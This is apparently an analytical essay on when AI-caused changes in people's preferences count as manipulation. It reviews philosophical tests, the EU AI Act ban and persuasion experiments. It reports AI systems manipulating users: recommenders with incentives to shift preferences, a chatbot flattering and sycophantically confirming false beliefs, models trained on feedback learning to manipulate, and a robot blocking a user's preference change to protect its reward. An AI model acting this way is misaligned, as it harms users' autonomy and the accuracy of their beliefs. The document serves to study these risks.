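Philosophers disagree about whose ideals determine whether influence is manipulative. Noggle used the manipulator's own, so a conspiracy theorist who believed the false stories he told Bob would not be manipulating him. Anne Barnhill used ideals that are actually in the target's interest, so the same stories could be manipulative. Noggle's version is hard to apply to a recommender, which may have no view about what Bob ought to believe. Barnhill's version avoids that problem but requires inspectors to know what is good for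 Bob.

The test works poorly for changes that don't come from reasoning. Most smokers learn nothing new from graphic pictures of diseased lungs, yet many people wouldn't call the pictures manipulative. A novel that makes a reader care about refugees works partly on her emotions, and Daniel came to love jazz by hearing it, not by considering arguments. If every influence that bypassed reasoning were illegitimate, people could acquire hardly any of their tastes legitimately.

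A narrower version would condemn only influences that make someone reason worse, but to apply it to desires, we need to know what that person has reason to want. Suppose South's residents ask for little because they value modesty. An official who thinks modesty is a virtue will conclude that they reason well, while one who thinks it keeps them poor will conclude that their reasoning has been damaged. The officials' disagreement about the clinic then becomes a disagreement about whether the residents reason well.

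### The person's own part in the change

Ammann proposes judging a change by how far the person determined it herself, including whether she could slow, stop or redirect it once it had started. Daniel went looking for something he only half understood, and could have given up at any concert. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend her first few meetings, but the cult's techniques then made it hard for her to choose anything else.

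An advantage of this test is that we can apply it without deciding whether loving jazz is good or whether Daniel had good reasons for it. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people trying to acquire a value often act on an early, partial grasp of it. Daniel couldn't yet give a jazz lover's reasons for loving jazz, but he sensed enough of its value to start listening.

Ammann accepts that some cases fall between manipulation and legitimate change. In one example, Finley has no interest in jazz until a recommender starts showing videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley doesn't seek the videos out, and the platform's commercial interests shape the recommendations more than Finley's curiosity does. But Finley can still close the app, and nobody drugs Finley or uses anything like Elsa's indoctrination.

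Childhood is the obvious difficulty for requiring that people be able to stop whatever is changing them. Children don't choose their first language and usually can't leave school, yet a love of reading acquired at school seems legitimate. Ammann says parenting and education should be used to test and improve the account. Adults can also have good reasons to give up their ability to stop. Someone may enter a treatment programme that won't let her leave for thirty days because she expects to want to leave after a few days.

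A person can make many small choices without controlling how her preferences change. She may press "next video" a thousand times, free to stop each time. But if the system has learned which video will make stopping least attractive, those choices are weak evidence that she directed the change. A better check would be whether people who try to stop or change direction usually succeed.

### Consent beforehand

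A person can ask for influence she would otherwise resent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a user who asks a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics. If it succeeds, the change in her interests is hardly a reason to object. They argue that a person who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded rather than manipulated.

A person can consent even to methods that wouldn't work if she noticed them. In a footnote to Colburn's article, a person who has failed to change her own character turns to an expert in covert preference change. She doesn't know what the expert is doing at any given moment, but she decided openly, and for herself, to undergo the change.

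Such a person needs some idea of what she is agreeing to, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this is impossible for some of life's most important choices. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman 2015) quotes Paul's definitions of two kinds of transformative experience. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience, and personally transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both.

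In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have done it, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. You can't imagine what being a vampire is like, so you might rely on their advice. But they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires. If becoming a vampire makes people love being vampires, they would recommend it even to someone who would hate it by their current preferences.

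A user deciding whether to spend the next ten years with an AI companion may face a similar choice. She can read about the subscription and the privacy rules, but she can't easily know how she would value human friendship afterward. Her signature shows that she agreed to start, but it is weaker evidence that she agreed to how the experience would change her. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, extend the point to groups, since a community can also make choices that change what its members care about in ways they can't fully anticipate.

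Asking for consent at every step helps prevent unexpected changes, but the person who consents may have changed since the last step. Suppose a user lets an app move her political views by 5 points a month on a 100-point scale. In January she would have refused any change of more than 20 points. By the end of May the app has moved her 25 points with her permission each time, because she judged each change by the views she held that month.

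Requiring consent also rules out too many legitimate changes. A bored pupil doesn't agree in advance to love mathematics, and people rarely consent to having a stranger's remark change their lives. Consent seems more useful for making an unusual method acceptable than as a requirement for every legitimate change. A user can still state meta-preferences about how a system may influence her, but she has to do so before she knows what some of those influences are like.

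### Approval afterwards

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, on the ground that nudges can make people better off "as judged by themselves". Under this test, the person affected decides whether a nudge helped, and that person usually knows more than an official about how their life is going.

Judging a nudge by whether it makes people better off by their own standards works well when they already had a clear goal. A sign that helps a traveller find her gate is a good nudge because she already wanted to catch the plane. Sunstein (2017) distinguishes such cases from those where people struggle with self-control in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, and accepts that the criterion is somewhat ambiguous.

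*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes the clearest example of this ambiguity, which comes from Sunstein's debate with the economist Robert Sugden. An employer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. If the default had been a more generous and expensive plan, Mary would have preferred that one. The employer therefore can't use her approval to decide which default to choose.

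Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that a person choosing whether to have a transformative experience might often be happy with her choice either way. They suggest that comparing her welfare under each option might settle the matter, though there may be no common measure for two very different lives. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, states their worry about nudges more sharply: the person judges the nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed her values.

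Approval is still some evidence that a change was legitimate, but it is weaker evidence the more likely manipulation is to produce approval too. Suppose we start out thinking that an app is equally likely to have taught a user or manipulated her, and that 90 per cent of people who are taught approve afterwards. If only 20 per cent of manipulated users would approve, her approval raises the chance that the app taught her from 50 to about 82 per cent. If 80 per cent would, the chance rises to only about 53 per cent.

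In the second case, regret is more informative than approval. Only 10 per cent of taught users and 20 per cent of manipulated users regret the change, so a user's regret lowers the chance that the app taught her to about 33 per cent. An auditor could therefore take complaints seriously without treating their absence as proof that the app didn't manipulate users. Regret doesn't prove manipulation either, because a patient may wish she had never heard an accurate diagnosis even though her doctor informed her legitimately.

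### Five cases

The details of a case affect which tests it passes, so these five need some filling in.

- Tutor: a bored twelve-year-old has to attend lessons. The tutor tells her he hopes she'll come to enjoy mathematics, finds problems that suit her, and she grows to love it.
- Health risk: a user asks an assistant about her blood pressure. It gives her accurate figures and says how uncertain they are, and she comes to rank plain food above salty food.
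- Companion: a lonely man talks every night to a program that flatters him. He doesn't know that its maker trained it to keep him talking. He comes to prefer it to seeing people and finds it painful to stop.
- Feed: a user's feed shows local jobs but never mentions a free evening college. She has no other source of news about it, and comes to prefer the job she has to any other life she can think of.
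- Conversion: an atheist argues about God with a religious friend for months. The friend says openly that he wants to convert him, and the atheist reads both sides and finally joins the church.

A pass means the test gives no reason to discount the new preference. For approval afterwards, the table assumes that all five people are happy with the result.

| Case | No hidden influence | Sound deliberation | Own part in the change | Consent beforehand | Approval afterwards |
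|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Pass |
| Health risk | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Companion | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Feed | Fail | Unclear | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Conversion | Pass | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Pass |

All five tests accept the health information, perhaps partly because it changed the user's beliefs more than her underlying preferences. She already wanted to avoid a stroke before she asked. The tests that look at how the companion changed the man all reject it, so only his approval counts in its favour. Approval can't distinguish any of these cases because everyone in them approves.

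The tutor's case fails the consent test because the pupil never agreed to the change, and it is unclear how much she took part in it because she did the work but couldn't leave. The atheist agreed to argue, but he may not have been able to imagine life as a believer. Most people would still accept both changes, which suggests that missing or uninformed consent is a reason to look more closely, but not enough reason to discount a preference.

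The feed is a harder case. The user may reason well about the jobs she sees, and nobody has told her anything false, but she never had the chance to want the college. The reason the feed left it out matters. If the platform had no information about the college, the omission would be an unlucky gap. If the platform left it out after learning that people who enrol spend fewer evenings online, the omission would look much more like manipulation, although her experience would be the same.

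### Four features of manipulation by AI systems

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation assume a human manipulator, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues wanted to describe manipulation by AI systems whose designers may never have intended it. They characterize it by four features, each of which someone would have to measure.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase its reward during training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, with arrows for causes. If a path runs from a decision through the user's preferences to the reward, the system has an incentive to control those preferences. This is probably the easiest feature to check, at least for someone who knows how the developers trained the system. But it can be unclear what to put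 in the diagram, and the reward isn't the only source of manipulation, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating the novels and websites in its training data.

Intent means that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll, Chan and colleagues don't claim that such a system has a mind like ours, and they still hold designers responsible for what it does. One way to measure intent is to change the consequences of an action and see if the system adapts. For example, researchers could retrain a chatbot so that flattery no longer improves its ratings. If it dropped the flattery and found another way to win approval, that would suggest it was systematically pursuing ratings. Other definitions depend on what the system expects to happen, which is hard to extract from a language model, and researchers haven't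 agreed on any of them.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people whether they are aware, but they may be mistaken, and some will say yes just because someone asked. Researchers could instead test how well users predict what the system will do. But a user might predict her feed well without knowing how it is changing her, and the designers may not know either.

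Harm usually means that a person is worse off than she would have been without the system's action. Judging harm therefore again requires choosing a baseline, as well as deciding what makes someone worse off. If people would have become more politically polarised without a recommender, it is unclear whether making them less polarised would harm them. Inspectors who agree that an emptied bank account is a harm may still disagree about almost any change in political views.

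These measures would be of little use to outsiders without access to the system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that popular platforms mostly keep their recommenders secret, and that a company has little reason to help publish proof that its product manipulates people. Researchers can still measure how far conversations shift users' beliefs, which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* proposes as a way to test whether a disclosure interface protects users. But the blood pressure figures also shifted a belief, so researchers can't tell from the size of a shift whether it was manipulative.

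Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid these difficulties, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that, like a strict ban on influence, it would rule out teaching.

### One model, two stories

Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that introduced Bob and Diana, argue that even with a good model of people's preferences, a system may be unable to work out what counts as manipulation. This may be so even if every case has a correct answer, so a developer may have to decide what counts.

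In the model, Diana has the same scores as Bob, with the trainer's nudges replacing the conspiracies. Her preferences change and revert as his do. The argument then has four steps.

1. An objective U gives a score to each possible history, meaning each sequence of situations, preferences and actions.
2. Every history in Bob's story corresponds to one in Diana's with the same structure and numbers, so a general-purpose U must score them equally.
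3. Whatever policy is best for Bob according to U is therefore best for Diana as well.
4. If the recommender should leave Bob alone and the trainer should nudge Diana, then U gives the wrong answer for one of them.

The conclusion holds for any U that uses only what is in the model, whether U is based on initial preferences, final preferences or a baseline without the system. But it depends on the judgement that the two cases call for different treatment. Someone who thinks a tired adult has every right to stay on the couch could consistently tell both systems to do nothing.

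A critic might object that the model is incomplete, because it should include anything that makes Bob's case different from Diana's. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant, and they expect that in practice cases people judge very differently will still get similar scores. A programmer could write separate rules for Bob and Diana, but not for every hobby, political party and holiday that a social media feed might lead someone towards.

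Telling manipulation from legitimate change requires knowing how the change happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgements change over time. Some may be developing considered views, and others may be answering inconsistently. Developers could give more weight to later answers in the first case and use methods that tolerate random errors in the second, but they would need to know which case applies.

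For Bob and Diana, a developer could record whether what the system told them was true, whether they knew what it was for, and whether they could switch it off. Suppose the conspiracies are false and Bob thinks his feed is a neutral news service, while Diana installed the trainer to get herself moving and can silence it for a day. A rule that uses these records can treat the two cases differently. The developer still has to choose between the tests, because she decides which facts to record and how much each one matters. But she can make that choice openly, and a court or an auditor can check it.

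### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, combines several of these tests. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three conditions hold. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

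The ban's reference to subliminal techniques resembles the hidden influence test, and its reference to impaired decisions resembles corrupted deliberation. Judging what people would otherwise have decided requires a baseline. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also has conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 place lawful persuasion outside the ban. They associate persuasion with openness and respect for people's autonomy, and manipulation with techniques that undermine those.

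*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the law was final, tried to clarify the word "purposefully" in terms of incentives, intent and covertness. It argued that intent could distinguish a systematic pattern of manipulation from an accident, without requiring humanlike planning. It also warned that covertness is a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. The final wording depends less on intent because it applies to a distorting effect as well as a distorting aim, though the technique must still be of a kind the law covers.

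Of the five cases, the companion is the most likely to fall under the ban, though a court would still have to find significant harm. The feed is less likely to, because it is unclear which technique it used or which harmful decision followed. The tutor, the health information and the conversion appear to fall outside it.

A legal ban also serves a different purpose from an aggregator's rule. Article 5 restricts which systems companies may sell or use, and because it requires significant harm, many doubtful influences remain legal. If a chatbot covertly gave a thousand users a slight preference for one park design over another, probably nobody would suffer significant harm. But those users could decide the town's vote, so the town would have reason to ask where their preference came from.

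### Wrongly preventing change

Ammann argues that an AI system can wrong people by preventing legitimate changes to their preferences, as well as by causing illegitimate ones. Someone who can no longer revise her values has lost something, even if she is content with the ones she has.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in the cooking game, where handling onions makes a player enjoy handling onions. The player starts out caring only about plates, and the robot maximises her initial preferences. In a far corner of the kitchen, she notices that she could carry an onion back with almost no extra effort. If she did, her tastes would move halfway towards onions, and she would prefer a different way of playing. That would lower the robot's score, so the robot has a reason to block her path to the onion.

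The robot never pushes her towards anything new. An auditor who compared her preferences before and after would find no change, and she would have no complaint. Elsa's friends can at least see that the cult has changed her, but nobody notices when someone never develops an interest. To find such cases, an auditor would have to look at what the system withheld, or compare its users with similar people who kept exploring.

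Just writing preferences down can have a similar but milder effect. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", in which making values too explicit weakens people's curiosity about the world and about the values themselves. Suppose a woman takes up walking for its own sake and tells an app her goal of 10,000 steps a day. The app helps her reach it so efficiently that she stops asking what she liked about walking, and never discovers that she would rather stop and watch birds.

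The people who aggregate preferences can also make this mistake by being too suspicious of recent changes. Suppose the town's twenty movable residents all come to favour A after talking to an assistant, which gave fifteen of them accurate information and flattered the other five. A wins 60 to 40 if everyone is counted, and 55 to 40 if only the five it flattered are excluded. Excluding all twenty produces a tie at 40 each and takes the vote away from fifteen people who were only given accurate information.

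## How much AI systems change people's attitudes and preferences

The assistant in that example persuaded all twenty of the residents who could be persuaded. Experiments with real people also find large shifts in opinion, at least in the minutes after a conversation. Most of these studies measure beliefs about facts or stated attitudes to policies. Fewer record real choices, such as signing a petition or giving money, and very few can show whether anyone's preferences changed permanently. An aggregator needs to know whether they did, because a person who gives a new answer may still rank outcomes as she did before.

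### Conspiracy beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. Belief fell by 20 per cent on average and the effect lasted at least two months, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). That would take someone from 80 to 64 per cent sure, so the typical participant doubted the theory more without giving it up.

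The result surprised people who thought conspiracy theorists don't respond to evidence. It also suggests that a chatbot could undo some of the recommender's effect on Bob. But Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

Both findings concern beliefs about facts, so they don't show that anyone's preferences changed.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

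An assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided, and two groups had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one of these two groups, hidden instructions made the assistant suggest text arguing that social media is good for society, and for the other, text arguing that it is bad. Afterwards, all participants answered a survey about social media, and 500 independent judges rated the opinions expressed in the replies.

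*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. That could happen without any change of mind, since participants could accept each suggested word with a single key press. In the survey, which is better evidence of a change of mind, those with the assistant were also significantly more likely to share its opinion. Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which they expected few entrenched views, so the effect might be smaller for abortion or immigration.

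A larger follow-up, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), tested more divisive topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The version published in March 2026 covered topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, gives the shift as roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. It also reports that people's attitudes shifted even if they didn't accept the suggested text, and that warning them about possible bias made little difference.

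Most participants didn't notice the bias, so this influence would fail the test for hidden influence. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model can also favour one opinion by accident, and that even its developers may not know. Their experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because they deliberately gave the assistant a strong bias. To estimate the effect of an ordinary assistant, researchers would have to measure the bias it already has and then test how much that bias changes people's opinions.

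### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments so far. Altogether, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models had instructions to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

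The average version of the chatbot moved people's answers by 9.4 points overall and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move answers by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

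Personalisation had little effect in these experiments, although many people fear that AI systems will persuade by tailoring arguments to each person's weaknesses. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Using a model trained with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Instructions mattered more. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one also told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

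Special training also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, as much as one version of GPT-4o, so a campaign wouldn't need a leading AI company's budget to do the same.

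Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate across all the experiments. The most persuasive versions were less reliable. They made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and six or seven of those were inaccurate. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

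### Chatbots against expert persuaders

An effect of 9 points is hard to judge without knowing what a person could do in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set leading models against several kinds of human persuader. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade, and didn't tell those people whether they were talking to a human or an AI system. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. These are the average shifts the humans achieved, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved people:

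| Human persuaders | Shift achieved by the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for the coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the average for the AI systems.

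Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word message, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and slow as the debaters', its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, whether or not the claims were accurate.

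The people they were persuading couldn't screen out the errors. They were about as likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false, and they felt as well informed by false claims as by true ones. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system. If those people voted that evening, an aggregator would count all of their support, including any based on a made-up statistic.

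The human persuaders were strangers to their audience, could only type, and couldn't paste in prepared text, so a friend, a family doctor or a canvasser at the door might do better. The audience had also agreed to take part in a paid study, where the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, many people would close the chat window long before that.

### Petitions and donations

Telling a researcher that you support something takes less effort than acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), 14,779 British adults talked to a chatbot about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share of people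 who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral conversation.

Other effects were smaller. People gave about 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. They also clicked 2.3 more times in a task where they could raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

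Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much the chatbot changed attitudes and how much it increased petition signing. Supplying facts about the issue changed attitudes the most and increased signing the least, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

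This makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. Suppose a resident has wanted the park protected for years and signs a petition after a chatbot asks her to. A town that counts signatures will record new support for the park, even though her preference hasn't changed. The chatbot has changed whose preferences the town hears about, and if it contacts only one side's supporters, that could change the decision as much as persuasion would.

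The contest with human experts also included a test with real money. People talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more. The 15 pence difference is impressive for a ten-minute typed conversation, but people may be more careful with a monthly payment from their own bank account.

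### What is left after several months

Persuasion that wears off in a week could decide a vote held that week without changing people's lasting preferences. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

The contest with debaters and canvassers has a longer follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the people from the three policy experiments rated the same issues again. These are the effects on their answers, in points:

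| Who had talked to them | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The canvassers' effect was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months later, people who received a new £1 bonus donated about the same amount whether they had talked to the AI, a canvasser or neither.

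Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as politeness to the researchers. That is a good reason to think some people's views really changed. But the follow-up repeated the questions about policies, so we can't tell from it whether people's preferences or their beliefs changed.

Suppose a chatbot tells a resident that a bus lane will cut her journey by ten minutes, and ten months later she still supports the lane. She may have come to prefer public transport, or she may still believe the lane will save her ten minutes. To find out, a researcher could tell her that the true figure is two minutes and ask again whether she supports it. If her support disappears, the chatbot had changed a belief, but if it survives this and similar corrections, a change of preference becomes more likely. The importance of factual claims in these experiments suggests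 that changes in belief explain a good part of the shift in attitudes. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that a long list of claims may also suggest to people that the case is strong, even if they take in none of the details.

### Ordinary conversations with Claude

In all these experiments, researchers told the model what to argue for. Most people who open a chatbot want help with something, and any influence on their views is incidental. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. Language models classified the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages.

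The study defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might tell her that the forest is worthless scrub, press her into ranking economic growth above nature, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view. Only the pressure to rank growth higher changes her preference, but all three could change what she tells the planning office.

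A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these harms. For value judgements, for example, they looked for users who handed their moral decisions to Claude. Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, the user proposed a belief and Claude enthusiastically confirmed it. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

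Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had taken an action that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had written, which they immediately regretted. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had actually made a value judgement that wasn't their own.

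This doesn't show that Claude never changes people's values, because the method could detect such a change only if the user objected to it in the same conversation. It would miss people who fully adopted a new value and people who came to regret the change only later. The study also covered only one company's assistant and looked at each conversation separately.

Users' ratings were no better at exposing the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had already adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed. This pattern is worrying for developers who train on ratings, because models trained on simulated feedback learned to manipulate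 users. But when Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's own reward models to choose among 32 possible answers, its choices were about as disempowering as random picks.

The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have changed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues say they can't tell which of these explains the rise.

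### Weeks with a chatbot or a feed

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 981 people to type or speak to a chatbot for four weeks and to have personal, practical or open-ended conversations with it. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to leave them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

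Fang and colleagues didn't assign how much each person used the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Because everyone in the study had a chatbot, the results don't show how they would have fared without one. The study also measured feelings and habits rather than preferences. Someone can become lonelier and still prefer an evening with friends to an evening with the program, so we can't tell from this study whether companions produce the change of preference imagined in the previous section.

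Feed-ranking experiments come closer to measuring a system's ordinary influence, because they study feeds people already use. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users with posts in reverse chronological order during the 2020 American election. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a noticeably different mix of content, but their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party didn't change significantly.

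Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they raised or lowered posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms in the feeds of 1,256 X users. This shifted how warmly people felt about the other party by a little over 2 points out of 100. They may have detected a change where Guess and colleagues did not because they targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility, while Guess and colleagues changed the order of the whole feed. But warmth towards a party is a feeling, and neither result shows what people would vote for.

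In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to either the platform's ranking or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the platform's ranking moved towards more conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way didn't move back. The ranking had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after the ranking was turned off. Neither switch changed which party people identified with.

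If that explanation is right, studies that only turn a ranking off can miss the effects it had when it was first turned on. For the same reason, asking people to take a break from a system may not reveal a population's uninfluenced preferences. Other trials don't settle the matter. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised trials of recommender systems on both sides. It also reports signs that people's messages to chatbots had become less varied.

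Seven weeks or three months is short compared with growing up with an AI assistant. We can't estimate the effect of ten years of use by multiplying the effect of one conversation. If people talk to an assistant every day, each conversation might renew an effect before it fades, or people might stop responding to arguments they have heard before. We can't tell which from experiments this short.

### A close vote and a lopsided one

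How much an effect of 2 or 3 points matters depends on how close the decision is. The following figures are made up to illustrate this. Suppose 1,000 residents each have a score from 0 to 100 for how much they favour policy A over policy B, and vote for A if their score is above 50. B voters' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 50. All the residents then use an assistant that moves their scores 3 points towards A.

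Only people who were within 3 points of the dividing line change their vote. They make up 6 per cent (3 in 50) of B's supporters.

| Vote before, A to B | Residents who switch to A | Vote after, A to B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 to 520 | 31 | 511 to 489 | A instead of B |
| 300 to 700 | 42 | 342 to 658 | B, as before |

The assistant changes more votes in the lopsided contest, but it changes the result only in the close one. On the same assumptions, the 1.9-point effect that remained after several months would turn a 480 to 520 vote into a tie. To overturn a 300 to 700 vote, the assistant would have to move everyone by more than 14 points, which is slightly more than the AI systems achieved even immediately after a conversation.

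The size of the shift needed also depends on how far B's supporters are from 50. A smaller shift would be enough if most of them were close to 50, but even a large one might change no votes if most were close to 0.

The illustration also assumes that everyone uses the assistant and that it pushes them all the same way. If it reached only half of the residents, about 16 would switch and B would win the close vote by 504 to 496. If a rival assistant pushed the same people equally hard towards B, the two effects might cancel out. When all residents rely on a single assistant, no rival offsets its effect, however small that effect is on each person.

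## What happens when a population's changed preferences feed back into the system

A small effect can grow if developers keep retraining an assistant on the views of people it has already influenced. Suppose a town's average support for policy A is 45 out of 100. The assistant tries to present the average view but leans two points towards A, so it presents 47. Each year residents move halfway from their own view to the one it presents, and nothing else changes their minds. If nobody retrains the assistant, support approaches 47 and goes no higher. If its developers retrain it every year on what residents now think, it presents 48 in the second year and 49 in the third. Support rises by a point a year and reaches 55 after ten years.

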